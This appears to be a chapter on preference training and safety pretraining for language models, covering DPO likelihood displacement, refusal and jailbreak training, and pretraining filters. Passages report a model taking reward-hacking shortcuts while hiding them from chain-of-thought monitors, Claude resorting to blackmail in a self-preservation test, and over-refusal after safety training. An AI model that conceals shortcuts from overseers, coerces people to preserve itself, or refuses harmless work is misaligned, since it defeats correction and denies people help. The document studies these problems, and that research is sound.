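Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y given x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that a frozen copy made before this training assigns. Each inner bracket is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. β is a positive number that the developer sets, and the margin m is β times the outer bracket. The function σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1.

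Suppose the bank's developer trains on the play request with β = 0.1. The chosen answer withholds the PIN, and the rejected answer is the scene that contains it.

| | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −20 | −22 | −2 |
| Rejected answer | −18 | −30 | −12 |

Before training, both changes are zero, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After training, the margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 12) = 1.0 and the loss is 0.313. Judged by the loss, training has gone well. The scene with the PIN is about 163,000 times less likely than before, but the good answer is also about seven times less likely.

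The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would be the same if the good answer had risen to −15 and the bad one had fallen to −23. The loss also has no term for other answers, which matter more than these two. A log-probability of −20 is a chance of about two in a billion, and the two stored answers together started with a chance of about 17 in a billion. Nearly everything the assistant might say to a customer is some other answer, and the developer has to hope that training shifts the probabilities of those answers in the right direction too.

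DPO does help locate the harm. If two answers begin with the same words, the shared tokens contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel out in the loss. When the chosen and rejected scenes are identical until the clerk speaks, the loss depends only on the digits and whatever follows them.

### When the good answer loses too

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

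To find out where the probability goes, they used the smallest case they could, in which a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement and the model answers with one token. They first fine-tuned each model to give the chosen token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
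|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | another spelling of "no"; Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of "no"; yes, Yeah |

The change in the first row is harmless because the model only switched to another way of writing "yes". In the other rows, training a model to prefer one word over a near-synonym made the opposite answer more likely.

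This happens because of how a model scores tokens. The model computes a list of numbers, h, from the text so far, and has a separate list, W, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's raw score is the dot product of its W and h. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves h in the direction of W for "No" minus W for "Never". The subtraction cancels much of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning.

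In a made-up example, each token has two numbers, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how plain it is. "No" is at (3, 1), "Never" at (4, 0) and "Yes" at (−3, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). Moving h by half of that lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 2. If the three words started at 60%, 30% and 10%, they end at 22%, 4% and 74%. "No" is now more than five times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely, but the model usually answers "Yes".

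For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that estimates how much displacement a pair will cause. Add up the model's h over every position in the chosen answer to get s⁺, and do the same for the rejected answer to get s⁻. The score is

s⁺ · s⁻ − s⁺ · s⁺

and a higher value means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The researchers trained three models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the range. The higher a set's scores, the more probability its chosen answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring sets the chosen answers gained.

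The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so a person reading the pairs could easily misjudge which ones are risky. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews earlier work in which several groups attributed displacement to pairs with similar answers, though each group measured similarity differently. It also reports that DPO tends to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning. Few answers to such questions are correct, so probability lost by the chosen answer will probably go to a wrong one.

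### Safety training that made models less safe

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two models that already had safety training to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was the preferred one. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the better answer.

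Because the models already refused most of the requests, both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals of held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The only aim of the training was to make the models refuse, so this was not the loss of safety that developers often accept in exchange for helpfulness.

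For the bank, such a pair would be two replies that both withhold the PIN, with one marked as worse because it is curt. Training lowers the probability of the curt refusal and can also lower the probability of other refusals, including the polite one.

The researchers next kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the rates fell again. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two harmful answers, and training on either type alone also reduced refusals. DPO on a separate set of human-labeled answers from many different models did not reduce refusals.

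A developer who builds pairs from a model's own answers should therefore check how many of the pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. If the model already refuses most requests, only a small minority may do so.

### Protecting the good answer

Instead of changing the data, a developer can change the loss. The usual method adds ordinary training on the chosen answer:

DPO loss − λ log π(y⁺ | x)

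The number λ sets the strength of the added term. In the bank example with λ = 0.5, the fall from −20 to −22 increases this term by 1.0, which outweighs the drop of 0.38 in the DPO loss. That change would now raise the total loss, so training would need one that lowers the good answer's probability less. In the refusal experiment, the extra term stopped refusal rates from falling, but filtering the pairs raised them more.

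Protecting the chosen answer doesn't protect everything else. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on preference pairs about company filings, using the extra term and averaging log-probabilities per token. Over eight runs, the chosen answers stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the margin came from suppressing the rejected ones. By the end, each token of a rejected answer was on average about 1.2 million times less likely. (That figure applies to the compressed form of the model used in training. On the uncompressed model, the margin was less than half as large, which works out at a factor of about 400.)

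Yuan tested the model on three tasks before and after training. Accuracy at extracting details from a filing fell by 0.55 percentage points, which is within the five-point margin that Yuan had decided in advance to treat as no change. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points at writing tool calls and by 30 points at sorting questions into five categories.

Most of the pairs had taught the model to prefer long analytical answers, but the sorting task needed only a label, so the training may have made the model worse at judging when to be brief. Three tasks are too few to establish this, and without a run that omitted the extra term, nobody can tell which part of the loss caused the damage. A developer who tested only the tasks in the preference data would have missed the worst of the damage.

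Scoring mistakes can also exaggerate side effects. Partway through Yuan's training, accuracy on the extraction task appeared to fall to 61.6%. The model had changed how it wrote section numbers, using "1" instead of "Item 1" or the reverse. With a scorer that accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%.

Researchers have proposed several other losses. Bounded-DPO, from *Rethinking DPO* (2025), guarantees a lower limit on the chosen answer's probability and makes training less sensitive to the rejected answer. SquaredPO, from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), strengthens the pull back towards the original model whenever a chosen answer loses probability. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three passes under plain DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

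*ACPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that handle images as well as text, treating the chosen and rejected answers differently so that the chosen one keeps its gains. It also shows how loosely researchers now use the term "displacement". In its test of plain DPO, the chosen answer's score rose early in training and then sank to about +2, while the rejected answer's score fell to −25. If those scores measure change from the original model, as they normally do in DPO, the chosen answer was still more likely than at the start, so no displacement had occurred by Razin and colleagues' definition. Nearly all of the gap between the two scores came from the drop in the rejected answer's score.

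The evidence that these losses beat plain DPO is mixed. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports that models trained with two earlier remedies, including the extra term on the chosen answer, had roughly half the alignment scores of models trained with plain DPO. The paper also argues against discarding difficult pairs and instead proposes a curriculum that controls the order in which the model sees easy and hard pairs. This seems to contradict the advice to filter, but Razin and colleagues expect displacement to be mostly benign in general instruction-following. Filtering could therefore be worthwhile for refusals but wasteful for other data.

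*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 19 alternatives with plain DPO on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five training runs per method. The best alternative scored 53.9% and plain DPO scored 49.8%, but no improvement was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A real gain of four points could easily go undetected with only five runs, so the alternatives may still be useful. The mathematics test also doesn't measure refusals. For safety data, choosing pairs with clearly different answers still has the most direct evidence.

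### How much wrong answers can teach

Training on bad answers is worth this trouble only if they teach a model more than good answers do. Hamdan and Yuret measured the effect of each separately, using their right-answer and wrong-answer versions of a model.

Suppose a model is asked which substance is a compound. The version trained on right answers gives "salt water" a score of −3.8 and "table salt" −4.0, so the wrong answer scores slightly higher. The version trained on wrong answers gives them −2.5 and −5.0. Subtracting the second version's scores from the first's gives −1.3 for salt water and 1.0 for table salt, so the right answer now scores higher by 2.3.

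When Mistral-7B was trained on school-science questions, increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 raised its accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points. The 64 additional answers took only eight training updates. In ordinary fine-tuning, doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. The final results were similar for other models and for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage.

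| Model | Test | Untrained | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Science questions | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science questions | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

The right answers were barely needed, since accuracy followed a similar curve when Hamdan and Yuret subtracted the wrong-answer version from the untrained model instead. They argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed for the test questions, so the model must have already learned those facts but given too much probability to plausible alternatives.

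Wrong answers that were near misses for the same question helped most, answers borrowed from other science questions helped less, and text from an unrelated test helped least. But even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, which is better than fine-tuning on right answers alone. Since a phrase about playing the piano can't teach a model that salt water is a mixture, some of the improvement must come from the subtraction itself, perhaps because it cancels out how natural an answer sounds regardless of the question.

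The HellaSwag results need particular caution because an older language model wrote that test's wrong endings, so the wrong-answer version may have learned to recognise machine-written text. The results on the science questions are better evidence because people wrote those questions.

The method also needs a list of candidate answers to score. Hamdan and Yuret say it can't easily generate text, and suggest using it to check answers or detect hallucinations. A developer who wants the model itself to write more accurately can use near misses as the rejected answers in preference pairs.

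### Two thousand pairs against jailbreaks

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) tested how few preference pairs a developer needs to make a released model safer. The team at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center gathered 2,949 dangerous requests from public datasets, sorted them by topic and applied 20 styles of jailbreak to them. The resulting collection, Egida, has 61,830 prompts.

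The researchers ran the training prompts through each of four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and kept the prompts that produced unsafe answers. They paired each unsafe answer, as the rejected response, with a safe answer from one of two unrelated models, as the chosen response. The rejected answers were therefore on-policy. Because every pair contrasted a safe answer with a harmful one, the design avoided the two-refusal pairs that caused problems for Razin and colleagues.

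The tests used topics and jailbreak styles absent from training. Attack success rates fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, and for three of the four models, most of the drop came within the first 2,000 pairs. At cloud prices, the largest training runs would have cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones.

The number of pairs mattered more than their variety. Training on more topics or attack styles sometimes helped, but not significantly. The model family also mattered a great deal. After 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the developers' technical reports to explain the difference.

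The success rates depend on labels from Llama Guard 3, which agreed with human reviewers 78% of the time on 1,000 answers. The reviewers agreed with one another 75% of the time, so the classifier is about as reliable as a person on this material.

Llama's responsiveness also had drawbacks. After nearly 4,000 pairs, the 70-billion-parameter version became the safest of the four models but also the most prone to over-refusal, declining more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. Its scores on multiple-choice tests barely changed, but its score on a written-answer test fell sharply. In a further experiment with 50,000 training items, the small Llama declined up to 70% of the hardest harmless prompts, while the large Qwen's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 items.

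Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise developers not to mix safe requests into this kind of training. Their advice seems to conflict with the WildJailbreak experiments, in which a model trained only on harmful requests refused more than half of the disguised harmless ones. Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the best mixture may depend on the training method. A developer who follows the advice should at least measure over-refusal during training and stop when it starts to rise.

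### Secrets inside negative examples

Penalising an answer during training exposes the model to it, so the model may remember what it contained. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model could later produce material that it had only been trained to avoid. The test used Pythia-160M, a very small model, and passwords of 16 tokens, with each token drawn from 26 possibilities.

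Training had three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO penalised 2,560 particular passwords after "regular", always with a random password as the chosen answer.
3. The model learned to write 95% of those penalised passwords after the word "reverse", while the DPO penalty continued. It never received a reward for writing the other 5%.

If the model had learned nothing usable about the last 5% of passwords, it would give each of their tokens a probability of 1 in 26 after "reverse". Over eight runs, the probability peaked on average 13% higher, at about 1 in 23. The model had stored passwords in order to avoid them, and when it learned to reverse the avoidance for most of them, the reversal spread slightly to the rest.

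The effect was real but small. Taking the best moment of each run biases the result slightly upwards, but new random passwords measured the same way stayed just below chance. A 13% gain per token makes a complete password about seven times more likely than chance, but with more than 10²² possibilities it is still extremely unlikely.

To produce the effect, Roger also had to use the two cue words and freeze half of the network during the second phase, and even then only some Pythia models showed it. In ordinary safety training, nobody deliberately rewards a model for reversing its penalties. Most jailbreaks don't depend on this kind of memory either, because the harmful material they produce was usually available to the model before safety training.

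A more practical risk is that penalizing a secret can reveal it. Someone who can see a model's token probabilities could look for suspiciously unlikely continuations, and a PIN that DPO has made far less likely than its neighbours would stand out. The bank's developer can avoid both problems by replacing the real PIN with an invented one before training, since the model needs to learn not to disclose PINs and can learn that from any four digits.

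### Hiding the behaviour instead of stopping it

A penalty can also teach a model to continue a behaviour but stop mentioning it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for shortcuts, such as getting a high score without doing the task properly. If training penalises a shortcut whenever the reasoning mentions it, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

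Google reported a case of this in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's safety work on its new model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any released model to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning.

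Over that run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

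Google also hid the reasoning from the scoring process in a comparable run, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. But it was only one small run, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model.

Keeping penalties away from a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), may not be enough to keep that reasoning informative. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple artificial environments where training penalised only the final answer. When answers were penalised for admitting to a certain form of cheating, the model also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. If the same thing happens in realistic training, an ordinary preference pair that rejects an answer for what it admits could also make the reasoning less informative.

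Developers can also train against a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for doing so several times. It acknowledges that Anthropic's risk report relies little on reading its models' reasoning, but argues that the incidents make it harder to know how well those models behave. Developers also sometimes use one model's reasoning to start training the next, so a model that was never penalised could still learn to leave things out of its reasoning.

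## Harmful text in pretraining: removed, rewritten or labelled

Developers apply refusal training and preference pairs to a model already trained on much of the internet. By the time a bank's developer teaches an assistant to withhold PINs, the model has probably been trained on forum posts about tricking a clerk into reading one out. A developer who controls pretraining can handle such a post earlier. They can remove it, leave it alone, label it as bad or rewrite it, for instance as an article that warns customers about the trick.

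Removal is the most common choice, but the filters are often broad. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model from November 2026, reports removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text. Its developers have not yet added filters for individual harms, so the existing filters would probably delete a leaked list of PINs but keep the post about tricking the clerk.

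### Marking text as good or bad

A simple way to mark text is conditional training, the 2023 method in which Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence or line. If cᵢ is the marker for sentence or line xᵢ, training raises

log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

Because the model learns to predict the markers along with the text, a model that starts from the "good" marker could still write a "bad" one partway through and continue in that style. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes preventing this by setting the probability of both markers to zero while the model writes. For code, the researchers blocked only the "bad" marker and let the model put a "good" one before each new line.

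Korbak and colleagues tested the method on models with 124 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They tested it separately for reducing toxic text, reducing personal data, and producing Python code that follows the language's style guide. A toxicity classifier gave text from an ordinary model an average score of 0.0141, and text from the conditionally trained model 0.0011. The same classifier had assigned the markers, so part of the drop may come from the model producing toxic text that the classifier doesn't recognise.

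Filtering did nearly as well. The researchers discarded documents with low average scores and repeated the remaining ones to keep the amount of training constant. The filtered models ranked first or second at avoiding unwanted text in all three tasks. In two of the tasks, however, their predictions ended up further from those of GPT-3, a much stronger model, than with any other method, which suggests a loss of general ability. Unlikelihood training, which penalises individual tokens, gave inconsistent results. It produced the model that best resisted attempts to elicit toxic text, but also the model that leaked personal data most easily under attack.

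The markers worked better the earlier they were introduced. The conditionally trained model's score for personal data was 0.0013 with markers throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth. An automated attacker needed ten rounds to push the model with markers throughout to a score that a model with late markers reached after one round. None of the methods stopped the attacker, whose results were still improving in the tenth round.

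A developer who uses two markers has to decide before pretraining what will count as bad, and changing the definition means starting again. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, replace the markers with 844 features, each with a description in ordinary language, and feed them to the model through a separate channel. Their reason for the channel is that an ordinary model has to guess from the preceding text what kind of text it is continuing:

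p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)

Here f is the kind of text, such as an encyclopedia article or a forum argument, and the sum runs over all kinds. Anyone who writes part of the text can shift the model's estimate of f, and some jailbreaks work this way. In the new design, the developer can set f directly and the text can't overwrite it. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model still followed its settings under adversarial prompts that defeated other steering methods on comparable open models.

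### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering, rewriting and labelling. They had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then used two cheaper classifiers to score the rest of the corpus. Each page got the higher of its two scores, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more safe ones.

The treatment depended on the score. A small Llama model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, adding context and using formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. One original page was little more than the caption of a souvenir postcard showing a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what happened and why.

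The researchers rewrote pages that scored 4 or 5 as dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and another declines and gives a reason. They then turned these dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong. For example, a mild post about bank fraud might become a lesson on protecting accounts, and an explicit guide to stealing PINs would become a conversation in which one person asks for such a guide and the other person refuses.

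The researchers also inserted a warning marker at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of their length, and never in safe ones. SafeBeam, a generation method that relies on this training, keeps several possible continuations at once and checks, at each step, the probability the model gives the marker as the next token. It drops the half with the highest probabilities and keeps the most fluent of the rest. For example, the bank's play might continue with "The clerk reads out" or "The clerk shakes her head". If the marker's probability is 20% after the first and 1% after the second, SafeBeam drops the first, even if it is more fluent.

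Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data, then gave them all the same safety training. After that, nearly all attacks failed against every model. Differences appeared once the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, since even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after the maths training |
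|---|---|
| All pages, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, plus markers, using SafeBeam | about 8% |

The model trained on only the safest pages was easier to attack than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The gap is only five percentage points, so another training run might not reproduce it, but the improvement from rewriting and refusals is much larger.

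The last row combines two changes, because SafeBeam both uses the markers and generates text differently. It also takes more compute, since the model has to work on several continuations at once. But the markers did have to be in the pretraining data. When the researchers introduced them only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%.

### What a model can work out from safe text

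Removing a harmful fact doesn't help much if the model can infer it from what remains. Li, Tang and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) with an artificial world of drugs and their effects. "Drug B leads to heart failure" is a legitimate warning about a side effect. The reverse statement, "heart failure can be caused by drug B", counts as harmful because it answers someone who wants to cause heart failure.

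The researchers removed every harmful reverse statement and trained a small model on the rest. The training data still included harmless facts in both directions, such as that a drug lowers blood pressure and that blood pressure is lowered by that drug, and the model learned to reverse the dangerous facts too. After safety training, it refused direct requests. But it gave harmful information 30.6% of the time when an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning.

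Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both figures close to zero. It also cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%, because the removed text covered side effects that a patient might ask about.

Rewriting did worse than removal here, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. This seems to contradict Maini and colleagues, but the harm in the artificial world comes from a single fact. A page that describes heart failure as dangerous can still teach the model which drug causes it.

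Image generators have a similar problem. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that models trained without any unsafe images still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. Filtering reduced the rate of unsafe output with little loss of image quality, but later fine-tuning on only safe images raised that rate again for every model.

Li, Tang and colleagues instead train the model to judge text as it writes. A small classifier adds a label, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining corpus. An unsafe label also names the type of harm and is followed by a stop signal. The model learns to write these labels itself, so it has a chance to stop after each passage of its own answer. Maini and colleagues' markers sit at random positions and may come before the harmful part of a page, so they don't teach the model to judge what it has just written,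 which is why they depend on SafeBeam.

The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters this way and then fine-tuned it on harmful requests with harmful answers. It complied with 7% of test requests, compared with more than 75% for Maini and colleagues' model, or more than 60% when that model used SafeBeam. But the 7% depends on the developer controlling the fine-tuning, because the researchers mixed about 30 of their own safety examples into the attacker's data and made the model begin every answer with a verdict. Without those two measures, compliance was 79.5%, so the method does little to protect a model that anyone can download and modify.

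Filters also give power to whoever writes the list of unwanted subjects. *Position* (2026) warns that a keyword filter can remove text about a historical event as easily as instructions for making a weapon. If the filtered data is public, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing.

### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tried leaving bad text in without labelling or rewriting it. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a cleaned web corpus plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so any change came from the added toxic text. They trained each version twice.

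As expected, the base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, at least up to 20%. The results of detoxifying them were surprising. The researchers mainly used steering, which finds a direction in the model's activations that separates toxic from harmless text and pushes the activations toward the harmless side while the model writes. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better for both.

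| Treatment | Clean model: toxicity | Clean model: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

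With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and it lost less of its general ability. Strong steering almost eliminated toxicity in the 4chan model, but raised its loss more than it raised the clean model's. On a second test, which used prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, the weakly steered 4chan model was more toxic than the strongly steered clean model, scoring 20.1 against 13.3.

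With more than 10% 4chan text, steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean model. Li, Chen and colleagues advise developers to find the best proportion by experiment. They also strongly steered the two models and attacked them with optimised suffixes. The attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

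The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so features share directions. Li, Chen and colleagues measure how much a feature i overlaps with the others by its "entanglement":

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where each v is the direction of a feature, scaled to length 1. Suppose the overlap between "toxic" and "informal" is 0.8. Pushing the activations five units away from toxicity then also pushes them four units away from informality, and the model starts to sound stiff. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only one unit. The hypothesis is that a model which has seen little toxic text stores toxicity in a direction that overlaps heavily with other things.

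The researchers first checked this in a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. They made some features rare in the training data, then gradually made them more common, and the entanglement of those features fell towards that of the rest.

For the language models, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on each attention head (one of the many small components that pass information between tokens) to tell toxic sentences from harmless ones. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in a model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. The 4chan model also had more heads with highly accurate classifiers, which matters more because steering acts only on the 30 best heads.

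This supports the hypothesis but doesn't explain the limit at 10%. The classifiers worked better on the 25% model than on the clean one, yet the 25% model was harder to detoxify than the 10% model. Something other than separability must also matter, perhaps that a model trained on more toxic text has a stronger tendency to produce it, which is harder to remove.

### When to start

If a model needs some exposure to harmful material, the developer must choose when to start it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues, ethics articles and markers from Safety Pretraining, and varied only when they introduced them. Their models, again with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on only safe pages until this material was added after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens. Another model trained only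 on safe pages.

The best starting point depended on how the model generated text:

| Generation method and test | Most robust start |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, before and after instruction training | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary sampling, after fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% |
| SafeBeam, at all three of those stages | 0% |
| SafeBeam, against optimised suffixes | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe, which agrees with Maini and colleagues' result. But the two groups share several researchers and used the same data, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

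Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam benefits from an early start because it needs a reliable link between the marker and harmful text, and longer training strengthens that link. In support, they found that a linear classifier could separate safe from harmful text most easily in the models that had seen markers from the beginning. For ordinary sampling, they hypothesize that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a good grasp of language, but they didn't test this.

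The advantage of SafeBeam with an early start disappears against optimised suffixes, and nothing in the experiment explains why. Timing is also confounded with quantity, since a model that starts at 60% sees much less treated material. Sam and colleagues point out that more material didn't consistently give safer models, so quantity can't be the only cause. But the error ranges for ordinary sampling come from generating answers five times, so they don't measure variation between pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues found with 150 small models that changing only the pretraining seed can alter which jailbreaks work.

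The treated pages also seem to have preserved knowledge that filtering removed. The model trained on them from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe pages. The difference averaged only about one percentage point across seven tests of general ability.

### Descriptions of AI behaving badly

Pretraining text also includes news, research and science fiction about AI systems, and much of it describes them deceiving or attacking people. A model that learns to continue text about a treacherous AI might act treacherously itself when told that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

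After Claude resorted to blackmail in a test using an invented scenario, Anthropic's researchers said they believed the source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation (The Next Web, 2026). Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of such text.

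The researchers measured the models' tendencies with 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had other models write thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, some choosing the good action and some the bad one. They left the remaining questions without documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

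One model read ordinary web text. Another read web text filtered with a list of blocked terms, which removed most text about AI, along with text about sinister non-human characters. In total, the filter removed about 9% of the corpus. Other models read ordinary text plus bad or good examples, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In some versions these examples appeared only near the end of pretraining. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives results for the questions with matching documents, asked with a prompt that tells the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

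| Pretraining data | Base model, questions with matching documents | Base model, other questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples in the last 9% only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good examples in the last 1% only | 1% | 1% | 9% |

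Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to questions without matching documents. But adding them lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the bad action and explains why it won't take it, so they are closer to Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages than to a clean corpus.

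The strangest result is in the third row. After the same post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining chose the bad action less often than the default model. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as Li, Chen and colleagues, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in later training.

That explanation can't be complete. The models in the third and fourth rows were trained on the same bad examples in the last 9% of training, and the only planned difference is that the third-row model had already been trained on about ten times as many. Before post-training, it should have chosen badly at least as often as the fourth-row model, but its rate was 51%, compared with 67%. Its rate even fell early in that last stage, while the proportion of bad examples stayed the same, and the researchers found no mistake in their set-up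 that would explain it. Each version comes from a single pretraining run, which took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so repeating the runs might not produce the same odd result.

The 21% also may not last. A forum summary of an earlier version, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that harmless fine-tuning moved models back towards the rates they had before post-training. Models whose pretraining data included more text about bad AI became worse again, while those whose data included only good examples of AI improved.

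### Why removal helps in some tests and hurts in others

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Filtering reduces the bad text that a model writes without being asked for it. This was true of Korbak and colleagues' small models, and the clean model in the 4chan experiment was less toxic than the others before any attempt to detoxify them. Tice and colleagues similarly tested what a model predicts an AI will do by default. Maini and colleagues, by contrast, tested how a model responds when a user asks for something harmful. To decline, the model has to recognise that the request is harmful, and a model trained on no text about stealing PINs may be worse at that.

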